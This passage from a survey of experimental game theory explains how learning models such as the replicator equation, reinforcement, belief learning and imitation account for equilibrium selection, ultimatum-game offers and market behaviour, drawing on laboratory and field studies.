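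Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested directly whether small differences at the start lead to different equilibria. Players choose a number from 1 to 14, and their payoffs depend on their own choice and the group's median. The game has a low equilibrium at 3 and a better-paying one near the top of the range, with a threshold between 7 and 8. If the median is between 3 and the threshold, the best response is lower than the median, so play moves down; if the median is just above the threshold, the best response is higher, so play moves up.

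Fictitious play predicts that a group whose median choice starts at 7 and a group whose median starts at 8 will move apart. In the experiment, small differences in where groups began did lead them to different equilibria, and some reached the worse one through what the researchers called "small historical accidents". One person choosing 7 instead of 8 in the first round can move the median across the threshold. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the first-round choices, which the Nash concept does not use.

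Even a known starting point may not be enough if the learning rule is unknown. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, by Golman and Page (2009), compares the replicator equation with best-response dynamics, in which a steady trickle of players switches to the current best response. In symmetric games with two actions, both rules lead from the same start to the same equilibrium, because both increase whichever action pays more. A third action can change this almost completely. One game in their family has these payoffs:

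| Payoff to a player who chooses | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| B | −998 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The population is stable when everyone plays A or when everyone plays B. If a third of the population starts on each action, C is the best response because it avoids any loss. Under best-response dynamics, people switch to C until fewer than 0.2 per cent still play A. B then becomes the best response and spreads until everyone plays it. Under the replicator equation, B's huge losses nearly eliminate it at once, leaving A and C in roughly equal numbers. A then earns more than C, so everyone ends up playing A.

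These payoffs are extreme. In a three-action game that Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl had used with human subjects, Golman and Page found that the two rules led to different equilibria from only a small share of starting points. Most experiments on equilibrium selection are therefore better evidence of whether people adjust towards higher payoffs than of which rule they use.

### Risk dominance and the very long run

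Game theorists have also tried to select an equilibrium without knowing where play begins. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in any other equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. In the earlier stag hunt, all-high is payoff-dominant, but all-low is risk-dominant because high effort earns an average of only 2.5 against an even mix, compared with 3 for low effort. All-low also has the larger basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium, because play reaches it from any starting point with less than three-fifths on high.

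John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988 that gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Crawford compared both criteria with the students' first choices in the large minimum game. Payoff dominance selects 7, which 31 per cent chose, and risk dominance selects 1, which 2 per cent chose. Most students finished at 1, however, so neither criterion describes both the beginning and the end of play.

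In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, argued that the risk-dominant equilibrium should prevail in the long run. In their models, players usually move towards a best response but occasionally choose at random, whether by mistake or as an experiment. If enough people do this at once, the population crosses into the other equilibrium's basin of attraction. In a group of 100 playing the stag hunt, it takes about 40 simultaneous errors to leave all-high and about 60 to leave all-low. If each person errs with probability ε, the probabilities are roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰. As ε shrinks, leaving all-low becomes vanishingly rare compared with leaving all-high, so the population spends almost all its time at all-low, wherever it started.

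The long run can be far longer than a laboratory experiment, in which groups play ten rounds or perhaps a hundred. In a group of ten, four simultaneous errors can be enough to move play away from the all-high equilibrium. If each player errs once in a hundred rounds on average, exactly four will err together about once in half a million rounds.

Crawford found that, for the effort games, this theory predicts that groups will end at the lowest effort whenever payoffs depend on an effort ranked below the median, such as the minimum, but that they could reach any equilibrium when payoffs depend on the median itself. This broadly agrees with the experiments. But the predicted long-run outcome does not depend on group size or on how play began, so the theory leaves out much of what the experimenters observed. In Crawford's own model, the random differences between players fade, and the group settles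 on an equilibrium that depends partly on its early rounds.

James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected in 1996 that the long-run result depends on how error rates vary with the situation. Suppose players in the group of 100 err with probability ε when most choose low but only ε² when most choose high, perhaps because people experiment less when they earn more. The probability of leaving all-high is then roughly ε⁸⁰, compared with ε⁶⁰ for leaving all-low, so all-high prevails instead. Bergin and Lipman proved that, with suitable error rates, the long-run outcome can be any equilibrium where the population would stay if nobody erred. Predicting the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore requires justifying the error rates as well as the adjustment rule.

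Friedman's 1996 sessions also produced contrary evidence, since groups in coordination games did not consistently favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Runs of 10 to 16 rounds cannot refute a theory about the very long run, but they show that it poorly predicts what people do in an experiment.

Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck tested in 2001 whether the size of a basin was enough to explain the outcome. They compared three stag hunts with these payoffs:

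| Game | High against high | High against low | Low against high | Low against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest incentive | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Middle incentive | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Weakest incentive | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

In all three games, high effort is the best response only if the opponent chooses it with probability p above 0.8, so all-low is risk-dominant and the basins of attraction are identical. The games differ in how much a player gains by choosing the best response. High effort's advantage is 50(p − 0.8) in the first game, 25(p − 0.8) in the second and 15(p − 0.8) in the third. The replicator equation therefore predicts that play will move at different speeds but reach the same equilibrium from any given starting point.

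People adjusted faster when the incentive was stronger, as the replicator equation predicts, but they were also more likely to end up at the inefficient equilibrium. A deterministic rule that depends only on thresholds doesn't predict the second effect. That effect makes more sense if choices are noisy, because a small payoff difference then influences choices less and chance influences them more.

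### Conventions between identical players

Sometimes players can coordinate only by doing different things. In one of Crawford's examples, two drivers meet at an intersection and succeed if one goes and the other stops. If nothing distinguishes them, evolutionary theory predicts that half of drivers will go and half will stop, so they will succeed only half the time. A traffic light gives them different signals, so every driver can follow the same rule and succeed every time. The payoffs don't determine whether green should mean go or stop.

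In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) tested whether such a rule would emerge in Hawk-Dove, where the two roles pay differently. Their 640 subjects, mostly students in Sydney, played in groups of 16 to 26. Each player lost 2 when two Hawks met and earned 1 when two Doves met. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 2 and the Dove nothing. The only stable mixture in a single population is one-third Hawks.

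In some sessions, players drew a red or blue card at random and learned their opponent's colour before each choice. The colours did not affect payoffs, but they let players treat reds and blues as two populations when they met. Evolutionary theory predicts that in these meetings one colour will end up playing Hawk and the other Dove, and that chance early in the game will determine which.

A convention of this kind appeared in 15 of the 16 sessions that began with Hawk-Dove and colours, on average by about round 16 of 32. The convention was easy to notice because the screens showed how often players of each colour had chosen Hawk and what they had earned on average. In sessions without colours, players chose Hawk about half the time instead of the predicted one-third, although that average includes the early rounds.

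The experimenters then added a third action, Cooperate, which paid 3 to each player if both chose it. A player could earn 4 by playing Hawk against Cooperate, and no Nash equilibrium includes Cooperate, so both standard and evolutionary theory predict that it will disappear. In the last 11 rounds of the 16 sessions that developed a convention, 81 per cent of meetings between players of different colours still ended with one Hawk and one Dove. But when two players of the disadvantaged colour met, both cooperated 90 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two players of the advantaged colour.

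The order of the games mattered too. Only one of the eight colour sessions that began with the three-action game developed a convention. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis explained the cooperation by adding a concern for fairness to players' payoffs, and suggested that experience of the convention had shaped what each colour considered fair. An adjustment rule based only on money can explain how one colour gained its advantage, but not why members of the other colour then cooperated with each other.

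## Can slow learning explain why ultimatum offers stay generous?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. Like a coordination game, it has many Nash equilibria, but here backward reasoning leads to only one of them, which people rarely play.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, analysed a version of the ultimatum game with 40 units to split, in which the proposer offers a whole number from 1 to 40. A responder's strategy is the smallest offer they will accept. Suppose the proposer offers 16 and the responder's minimum is 16. A lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, a higher one would leave the proposer with less, and the responder prefers 16 to nothing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for every number from 1 to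 40.

Nearly all of these equilibria depend on a threat that the responder would have no reason to carry out. A responder who is offered 15 gets nothing by refusing, and so should accept. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring the players' strategies to be an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The responder must then accept any positive offer, so the proposer offers 1.

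In the first ultimatum experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, the most common offer was half. According to Hauert's *Ultimatum game*, 60 to 80 per cent of proposers in most studies offer between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and only 3 per cent offer less than 20 per cent. About half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent.

### How refusals can survive

Gale and colleagues argued that people learn to play the ultimatum game by trial and error, and that this need not teach responders to accept low offers. Refusing low offers never earns a responder more than accepting them, but it earns less only when a proposer actually makes one. If proposers stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them, responders have few chances left to learn.

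A small version of the game shows how this works. Proposers have 4 units and offer either 2, which responders always accept, or 1, which responders may refuse. Let x be the share of proposers who offer 2, and y the share of responders who would accept 1. A high offer leaves the proposer with 2 units, and a low offer earns 3y on average. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

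The last factor in the second equation, 1 − x, is the share of proposers who make low offers. When y is one-half, acceptance of low offers rises at a rate of 0.125 if half of all offers are low, but only 0.0025 if one in a hundred is. If low offers disappear while y is still below two-thirds, x and y stop changing. Proposers then do best by offering 2, because a low offer would earn less than 2 on average.

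This result might depend on low offers disappearing completely, which can happen under the replicator equation but may not happen in real populations. Gale and colleagues therefore added errors, which they explained by saying that people play many different games and occasionally learn a strategy that suits a different game. They modelled this as a constant drift towards an even split between the two actions, adding δ₁(½ − x) to the first equation and δ₂(½ − y) to the second, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the error rates of proposers and responders.

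These errors have opposite effects. Proposers' errors keep some low offers in circulation, so responders continue to learn to accept them. Responders' errors pull y back towards one-half, where a low offer earns only 1.5. When errors are rare and nearly all offers are high, the two forces balance if

δ₂/δ₁ = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

When y is between one-half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. High offers can therefore persist only if responders err at least about 5.8 times as often as proposers. If they err ten times as often, y settles at about 0.53, and a low offer earns about 1.6. Since only the ratio matters, high offers can survive even when both error rates are tiny. But the subgame-perfect equilibrium is also stable, so the outcome depends on where play starts.

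The result also depends on the payoffs. If proposers kept 5 units instead of 3 when a low offer was accepted, low offers would earn them an average of 2.5 even if half of responders refused. High offers would then disappear regardless of the ratio of error rates.

### The simulated offers

Gale and colleagues then simulated the 40-unit game, starting with every strategy equally common. When responders erred at least ten times as often as proposers, offers settled at 9 units. They settled at 7 when both groups erred equally often, at 2 or 3 when responders erred a tenth as often, and at 1 when they erred a hundredth as often or less. Even in the simulations that ended at 1, offers first paused at 7 or 9.

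Gale and colleagues justified a higher error rate for responders by assuming that people pay more attention when they have more to lose. When offers are at 9, a proposer can lose 31 units by choosing the worst strategy instead of the best, but a responder can lose only 9. In one version of their error formula, this gives error rates of 0.3 per cent for proposers and 1 per cent for responders. Offers settled at 9 in all sixteen versions that they tried from this starting point. The assumption about attention is reasonable, but they did not measure anyone's error rate.

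An offer of 9 out of 40 is also well below what people usually offer. In one set of simulations, populations that started with equal splits ended with offers of 10, a quarter of the money. Gale and colleagues suggested that people bring norms to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where power is usually more evenly divided, and that most experiments end before learning has finished. They also warned against attaching much importance to the 20 per cent figure, since other assumptions about errors give other numbers. The model therefore explains why offers don't fall to almost nothing better than it explains why so many people offer half.

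### Three games with similar predictions

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared the ultimatum game with two others in which the subgame-perfect equilibrium also gives one player nearly everything. In one of these, the market game, several buyers, usually nine, each bid for an object that is worth the same to all of them, and a seller accepts or refuses the highest bid. Competition should push the price to the object's full value.

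In the best-shot game, two players contribute to a public good one after the other, and only the larger contribution counts. Each pays 82 cents for every unit they contribute. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best by contributing four units, in which case the first earns $3.70 and the second earns 42 cents.

In the experiments, subjects played ten rounds in a fixed role with changing opponents. The ultimatum and market games took place in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States.

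| Game | Subgame-perfect prediction | Play by round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Market | the price is all, or nearly all, of the object's value | reached in all four countries |
| Best-shot | the first player contributes nothing and the second four units | the most common outcome; all first players contributed nothing when they knew both players' payoffs |
| Ultimatum | the proposer keeps all, or nearly all, of the money | the most common demand was still 50 per cent in the United States and Slovenia, and 55 to 60 per cent in Japan and Israel |

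Roth and Erev simulated all three games with a form of reinforcement learning in which payoffs accumulate, so each new payoff affects choices less and learning slows. The model gives players no information about their opponents' payoffs and includes no concern for fairness. Roth and Erev set the simulated players' starting tendencies to match what people in each country had done in the first two rounds.

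In the simulations, play moved quickly towards the predicted equilibrium in the market and best-shot games but not in the ultimatum game. When a responder refuses a demand for 90 per cent, the responder loses only 10 per cent, but the proposer loses the 60 per cent that a more modest demand might have earned. So proposers learn to avoid extreme demands faster than responders learn to accept them. As those demands become rare, responders learn even more slowly.

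The simulations also reproduced some of the differences between countries. The most common demand in the Israeli simulations typically rose from 50 to 60 per cent by about round four, while in the Slovenian ones it was typically still 50 per cent after 1,000 rounds. The match was worse for Japan, where the most common demand rose above 50 per cent within ten rounds in the experiment but typically took more than 600 rounds to do so in the simulations. Part of this gap may come from rounding, since the simulations treated a demand of 55 per cent as 50.

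It is easy to predict that ultimatum offers will hardly change over ten rounds, particularly with a model that starts from the offers people actually made. The results for all three games together are more convincing, because the same rule produced quick change in the two games where people's play changed quickly, and slow change in the ultimatum game, where it did not.

Gale and colleagues explained the contrast with the best-shot game in a similar way. In their simplified version, a first player who makes the high contribution earns 0.4, while one who makes the low contribution earns 3.7 if the second player contributes instead. The high contribution earns more on average only if fewer than 11 per cent of second players would contribute after a low one. Errors that push this share towards half raise it far above that level. In the small ultimatum game, high offers earn more as long as fewer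 than two-thirds of responders accept low ones.

### What "intermediate term" means

Roth and Erev used "intermediate term" to mean the period after the learning curve flattens. In their simulations it began after tens of rounds, and in the ultimatum game it could last for thousands or even hundreds of thousands. Play can look settled during this period even though it is still changing very slowly.

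Roth and Erev tested three versions of their learning rule. In one, players abandoned any action whose probability fell below 1 per cent. In another, they kept trying actions close to the ones that had earned payoffs. The third added gradual forgetting, so that recent payoffs kept some influence. All three gave similar results over the first hundred rounds. When they ran five ultimatum games from random starting points for a million rounds, only the version with forgetting reached the subgame-perfect demand in all five. Roth and Erev concluded that theorists should give more attention to the intermediate term.

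Gale and colleagues agreed that most ultimatum experiments end before learning has finished, but they wanted experiments that last long enough to show where play ends up. They argued that the path and speed of learning depend on fine details of the learning rule, while the long-run result often depends only on its broad features.

### Learning against fairness

The rival explanation is that responders refuse low offers because they resent unfair treatment and will give up money to punish it, and that proposers offer more because they expect this. Gale and colleagues objected that a suitable definition of fairness can justify almost any outcome, and that fairness theories do not explain where the norms come from. In their view, people who say they refused an offer because it was unfair may be rationalising a habit.

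Abbink, Bolton, Sadrieh and colleagues (2001), in *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. The proposer could offer an equal split of 5 each or an unequal one of 8 and 2. A responder who refused always got nothing. In half the sessions, refusing the unequal split also left the proposer with nothing, but in the other half it gave the proposer 10. Only the responders knew which version they were playing.

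If responders learn only from their own payoffs, the two versions are identical to them, since accepting the unequal split pays 2 and refusing pays 0 in both. If they want to punish the proposer, they should refuse more often when refusing harms the proposer. *最終提案ゲームにおける適応的学習と懲罰*, a Japanese replication by Ishihara (石原), gives the original results for 160 students in Germany who played eight rounds each. Responders refused 19.6 per cent of unequal offers when refusal hurt the proposer and 5.9 per cent when it rewarded the proposer. Neither rate changed significantly over the rounds.

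Proposers did learn. Those who had met more refusals became less likely to make unequal offers, and those who had met more acceptances became more likely to make them. Even so, more than 80 per cent of offers in both versions were unequal. In the version where refusal hurt the proposer, an unequal offer still earned about 6.4 on average, compared with 5 for an equal one. Responders did have a taste for punishment, but it was too weak to make equal offers more profitable.

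In Ishihara's replication, Japanese students refused 54.6 per cent of unequal offers when refusal hurt the proposer and 5.3 per cent when it did not. At the higher refusal rate, an unequal offer earned the proposer about 3.6 on average, and proposers made more equal offers than in Germany. The comparison between countries is uncertain because the two experiments differed in their payments and equipment, but the effect of punishment appeared in both.

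Learning models take players' initial habits as given, so a supporter of learning could reply that responders brought different habits to the two versions of the game. But those habits would have to depend on what happens to the other player, which reinforcement models leave out. In the earlier version of the paper, Abbink, Bolton and colleagues (1996) concluded that a complete theory must predict how people begin as well as how they change.

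### Do responders learn at all?

In most experiments, proposers and responders gain experience at the same rate, so responders rarely see many low offers after the first few rounds. In *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003) varied how much experience each role gained. If the learning models are right, responders who gain enough experience relative to proposers should start to accept low offers. They reported that their design made this learning visible for the first time. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues likewise found that repeated play becomes more or less equal depending on which role gives way first.

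A wider comparison of experiments, Cooper and Dutcher's *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, supports a different explanation. They found that as responders gain experience, they accept high offers more often but also refuse low ones more often. Responders are also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one was larger. Cooper and Dutcher concluded that reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or unkind treatment, fits this pattern better than adaptive learning. Slow learning can explain why proposers stop trying low offers, but if experienced responders refuse those offers more often, proposers also have a good reason not to try them again.

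## Do people adjust as the replicator equation says?

Gale and colleagues used the replicator equation to model how people learn to bargain. The equation comes from biology, where it describes strategies spreading through reproduction, but people could also follow it by copying others who earned more or by repeating whatever had paid them well. Theorists have derived it from both kinds of behaviour.

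### Copying people who earn more

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked how people should learn if they remember only the current round and can see one other person's action and payoff. They want a rule that never lowers their expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the actions happen to pay. Any such rule must limit them to keeping their own action or copying the one they saw, because an action they did not see might be the worst available. Of the rules that raise expected payoffs fastest, only one never copies a person who earned less. It copies a person who earned more with probability

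(their payoff − own payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

Payoffs in the Hawk-Dove game run from −2 to 8, so the denominator is 10. Suppose that half the population plays Hawk, opponents meet at random, and a Hawk and a Dove then see each other's results. Four combinations are equally likely:

| Hawk earned | Dove earned | Who may switch | Probability of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
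| 8 | 0 | the Dove | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4 | the Dove | 0.4 |
| −2 | 0 | the Hawk | 0.2 |
| −2 | 4 | the Hawk | 0.6 |

On average, the Dove switches with probability 0.3 and the Hawk with probability 0.2. The difference of 0.1 is Hawk's average advantage of one point, divided by 10.

The same thing happens with any number of actions. Write xᵢ for the share of people using action i, uᵢ for its average payoff, ū for the population average and R for the range of payoffs. In a large population, the share of people who use j and see i is xᵢxⱼ, and so is the share who use i and see j. The net flow from j to i is therefore xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)/R, and adding up over all j gives

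change in xᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)/R.

This is the replicator equation in round-by-round form. In the example, the share of Hawks rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent in one round, so ten rounds correspond to one unit of time in the continuous equation.

The result depends on people responding to how much more the other person earned. Schlag showed that a cruder rule, "imitate if better", can spread an inferior action when payoffs depend on luck. In Hawk-Dove with random matching, a Hawk who meets a Dove earns more than any Dove, and a Hawk who meets another Hawk earns less than any Dove. If the share of Hawks is p, Doves who see a Hawk therefore switch with probability 1 − p, and Hawks who see a Dove switch with probability p. These flows balance when half the group plays Hawk, so the group settles there instead of at the Nash equilibrium of two-thirds, even though Hawks still earn 3 on average and Doves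 only 2.

Schlag also found a rule that has the same average effect as proportional copying but ignores the other person's payoff: people copy whomever they see with a probability that rises as their own payoff falls. Gale and colleagues used a variant of this rule in their ultimatum model, where people switch when they earn less than a randomly varying aspiration. Evidence that a group follows the replicator equation would therefore not show that its members compare their earnings with one another's.

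### Repeating what paid well

A person can also follow the equation without watching anyone. Cross's reinforcement rule raises the probability x of an action that has just paid V by αV(1 − x) and cuts every other action's probability by a fraction αV. If xᵢ is the player's probability of choosing action i, its expected change is

xᵢαuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼαuⱼxᵢ = αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

The first term covers rounds in which the player chooses i, and the sum covers the other rounds. ū is the player's own average payoff. For example, suppose two actions pay 0.8 and 0.6, the player starts by choosing them equally often, and α is 0.1. The probability of choosing the better action next time is 0.54 if the player has just used it and 0.47 if the player has just used the worse one. The average is 0.505, which matches the formula.

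Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that their learning process converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. In a working-paper version, they identified conditions under which this holds. Without them, a second effect appears, which they called "probability matching". The term usually describes people who choose an action in about 70 per cent of rounds when it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, although they would do better to choose it every time.

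The replicator equation approximates learning well when players adjust in small steps, but learning is then slow. With a step size of α = 0.1 and payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of the better action takes about 110 rounds to rise from 50 to 90 per cent under the equation, while most of Friedman's runs lasted 10 to 16 rounds. With α = 0.5, the same rise takes about 22 rounds, but the player has a 13 per cent chance of never trying the better action.

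Copying and reinforcement can also change a group's behaviour differently. When people copy one another, the equation describes the shares of the whole population, but when they learn from their own payoffs, it describes each person separately. In a group of twelve, if everyone chooses Hawk half the time, they all start to choose it more often. But if six always choose Hawk and six always choose Dove, reinforcement changes nobody's behaviour, even though Hawks earn more on average. A group of reinforcement learners can therefore adjust more slowly than the one-population equation predicts, even if each member follows a replicator equation of their own.

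### Replicator dynamics against belief learning

Yin-Wong Cheung and Daniel Friedman tested the equation directly in *A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (1998), comparing how well it and a simple model of belief learning explained players' choices. Their 18 sessions, with 8 to 16 players each, produced more than 100 runs of at least ten rounds. The games had two actions per player and an interior equilibrium, in which both actions are in use. Some runs had one population and others two.

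To fit the replicator equation to a series of rounds, a researcher has to estimate at least how fast people adjust. In its simplest form,

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + κpₜ(1 − pₜ)D(pₜ),

where pₜ is the share playing the first action, D is that action's payoff advantage and κ is the speed. Cheung and Friedman's kind of belief learning resembles noisy fictitious play with weighted memory, so the researcher has to estimate how long players remember, how strongly they respond to expected payoffs and whether they lean towards one action regardless of payoffs.

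If every player has their own memory and responsiveness, the belief model has far more free parameters than the replicator equation, so it could fit better just because it is more flexible. Cheung and Friedman therefore removed the differences between players and between treatments from the belief model, although they knew these differences were highly significant. Belief learning still explained the data better, narrowly with one population and by a wide margin with two.

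The restriction makes the result stronger evidence against the replicator equation, because belief learning outperformed it even without differences that are known to matter. We don't know how much larger the margin would have been without the restriction. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to data already collected, but may not help predict new data.

The factor p(1 − p) may explain part of the difference between one and two populations. In a one-population game like Hawk-Dove, play usually stays near the middle, where this factor hardly changes. With two populations, nearly everyone in one group can end up using the same action, where the factor is close to zero. In Friedman's game between buyers and sellers, if 10 per cent of sellers are honest, inspecting earns buyers 0.8 more than not inspecting. Under the replicator equation, the share of buyers who inspect then rises at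 a rate of 0.20 if half already do, but only 0.038 if 5 per cent do. Buyers who form beliefs about the sellers have the same reason to inspect in both cases.

Cheung and Friedman had measured the differences between players in an earlier study, *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997). Some players gave nearly equal weight to all past rounds, as in classical fictitious play. Others responded only to the latest round (Cournot learning), and some were in between. Versions of the model that treated everyone as an average player fitted significantly less well and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

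Hawk-Dove shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a player's opponents chose Hawk in each of nine rounds and 80 per cent chose it in the tenth. A player who gives all ten rounds equal weight expects 53 per cent to choose Hawk next and prefers Hawk, while one who remembers only the last round expects 80 per cent and prefers Dove. A player halfway between them, with δ = 0.5, expects 65 per cent and is almost indifferent, unlike either of the others.

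Mixing learning rules can also change where a group ends up. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that in certain games a mixture of two rules almost always reaches an equilibrium that a population using only one of them almost never reaches. Even a very small chance of using the other rule can be enough. The 1998 comparison shows which of two models describes the average better, but it is weaker evidence for either model's prediction of where a varied group will settle.

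### How different are the two models?

Hopkins (2002) showed in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* that reinforcement and belief learning are much more alike than they look. On average, stochastic fictitious play and reinforcement learning with experimentation both move according to the replicator equation with an extra term.

The logit rule makes the connection easy to see. Let p be a player's probability of choosing the first of two actions, and let L = log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when both actions are equally likely and rises with p. Let D be the first action's payoff advantage over the second, given what opponents are currently doing. Under the replicator equation with speed κ, L changes at the rate κD.

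Under noisy fictitious play, L equals λ times the advantage the player expects. If each round moves beliefs a fraction γ of the way towards the opponents' latest choices, then

change in L = γ(λD − L) = γλD − γL.

The first part, γλD, is the replicator equation with speed γλ. The second part pulls the player back towards choosing both actions equally often. The two parts cancel when L = λD, which is the logit quantal response equilibrium. Experimentation has a similar effect on a reinforcement learner, because the learner keeps trying actions that have given low payoffs.

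So a group's convergence may be weak evidence of how its members learn. According to Hopkins, stochastic fictitious play and perturbed reinforcement learning often lead to the same long-run behaviour, and any mixed equilibrium that is locally stable under the first is also locally stable under the second. The main difference observable in data is speed, since players learn faster under stochastic fictitious play. A belief learner who watches an opponent finds out how well both actions would have done, whereas a reinforcement learner finds out only about the action they used.

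Speed is an imperfect test because an experimenter doesn't know α, γ or λ in advance, so a fast reinforcement learner and a slow belief learner may look much the same. *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of learning theory, also describes the experimental data on learning as noisy. Experimenters can separate the models better by changing what players see. Hiding opponents' choices removes information that a belief learner needs but doesn't affect a reinforcement learner. Players in Mookherjee and Sopher's matching pennies game did behave differently when they had no information about their opponents' moves.

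Hopkins's result also implies that the winning model in Cheung and Friedman's comparison is itself a modified replicator equation if players respond to their beliefs by a logit rule. The evidence then counts against the equation's exact form more than against the idea that people drift towards higher payoffs. Pangallo, Sanders, Galla and colleagues (2022) note that the EWA model also includes a version of the replicator equation as a special case.

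### Imitation in markets

None of this shows that people copy one another, which they can do only if the experiment shows them other people's results. Economists have often run such experiments with Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

The outcome depends on whom people copy. Suppose four firms produce at no cost and the price is 100 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium each produces 20, the price is 20 and each earns 400. If one firm raises its output to 22, the price falls to 18. That firm now earns 396, but the others earn only 360. Anyone who copies the most profitable firm will therefore produce more. This continues until each firm produces 25 and the price is zero, which is the competitive outcome. Crawford's explanation of falling efforts in the minimum game has the same logic. In both cases a change spreads,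 even though it hurts the person who makes it, because it hurts the others more.

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this in 1999 by varying what participants knew about the market and about each other. Some participants copied successful firms when they had the information to do so, and markets were more competitive when they did. Others moved towards best responses. Information about rivals' outputs and profits made markets more competitive, while information about demand and costs made them less so. The information available to participants could therefore move them towards or away from the Nash equilibrium.

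The competitive result is consistent with Schlag's derivation because the two settings differ. Schlag's players copy people in the same position who face other opponents, so their own choices barely affect the payoffs of those they copy, whereas people in a market of four firms copy rivals whose profits they have just reduced.

In *Learning to collude*, Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006) let students who competed in many markets copy one another. In each session, nine or ten students chose among six rules for setting output, such as always producing the Cournot quantity or matching the rival's output. Each student's rule then played against everyone else's in separate two-firm markets. After each round of these markets, called a "day", students learned their own profit and the group's average. In some sessions they could also pay a fee to see the rule and profit of one randomly chosen student.

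Average profits over the last ten days were about 625 in the four sessions with the option to imitate and about 604 in the five without it. The predicted profit is 576 at the Cournot equilibrium and 648 under collusion. The option therefore went with slightly more collusion, not more competition, but nine sessions are too few to establish the difference. Dixon and colleagues found that students mainly followed aspiration rules, changing strategy when they earned less than average, rather than simply repeating what had paid well.

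People may also copy an action because it is common. In a laboratory experiment by McElreath and colleagues (2008), most participants used both the average payoffs of others and the popularity of each option. Popularity already affects growth in the replicator equation, since people see common actions more often. But if people also prefer an action because it is common, it can spread faster than its payoff advantage alone would cause.

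### The lowest unique number

In one field study, imitation seems to have brought tens of thousands of people close to a Nash equilibrium. Mohlin, Östling and Wang analysed a Swedish lottery called Limbo in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games* (2018). Players chose whole numbers from 1 to 99,999, and the winner was whoever picked the lowest number that nobody else picked. Each bet cost about one euro, and the prize was at least 100,000 kronor, or about 10,000 euros. The data cover the first 49 days, with an average of 53,783 bets a day.

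The only symmetric equilibrium gives every number some probability and is hard to calculate, so players are unlikely to have worked it out. Yet they quickly came close to it. Reinforcement learning is far too slow to explain this, since most players never won and so had nothing to reinforce. Responding to the previous day's choices would not have helped much either, because on 43 of the 49 days players had chosen every number below the winning one, so no unused number would have beaten it.

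Mohlin and colleagues propose that players copied winning numbers and numbers close to them. In their model, each number has an attraction that grows when it or a similar number wins, and players choose numbers with higher attractions more often. For example, if 10 wins and the similarity window is 3, 10 receives a third of the total increase in attraction, 9 and 11 receive two-ninths each, and 8 and 12 receive one-ninth each. To learn this way, players need to know only the winning number, which appeared on television every evening.

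Without the similarity weights, the expected motion of this process is approximately the replicator equation multiplied by the expected number of players. The multiplier appears because players here learn from everyone's wins, whereas reinforcement learners learn only from their own. Mohlin and colleagues proved that if the process settles at a point, that point is almost certainly the symmetric Nash equilibrium, and they used simulations to check that the process did not cycle.

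Lottery players could let a computer choose for them or download the full list of past choices, so the field data alone do not show that people imitated. In the laboratory version, players learned only the winning number about others' choices. About 27 people played in each of 49 rounds, choosing numbers from 1 to 99 for a prize of $7 per round. Imitation explained their choices better than reinforcement did, and fictitious play could not apply because players never saw the other choices.

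Mohlin and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the model to this game, so they tested it on three others. In one, the winning number was the second-lowest unique number, and in another it was the unique number closest to the middle. The model explained choices in both games at least as well as in the original. The third was a beauty contest, in which players try to guess a number calculated from everyone's guesses. Play reached equilibrium so quickly that imitation helped explain choices only in the first few rounds.

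## Do learning models predict play better than Nash equilibrium does?

Mohlin and colleagues tested their imitation model on other games because they had designed it for one lottery. Every learning model raises a similar concern because researchers can choose its parameters, such as the speed of adjustment, to match the data, whereas Nash equilibrium has no parameters to adjust in games like O'Neill's. A fair comparison therefore tests a learning model on choices that were not used to estimate it.

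### Past payoffs or beliefs?

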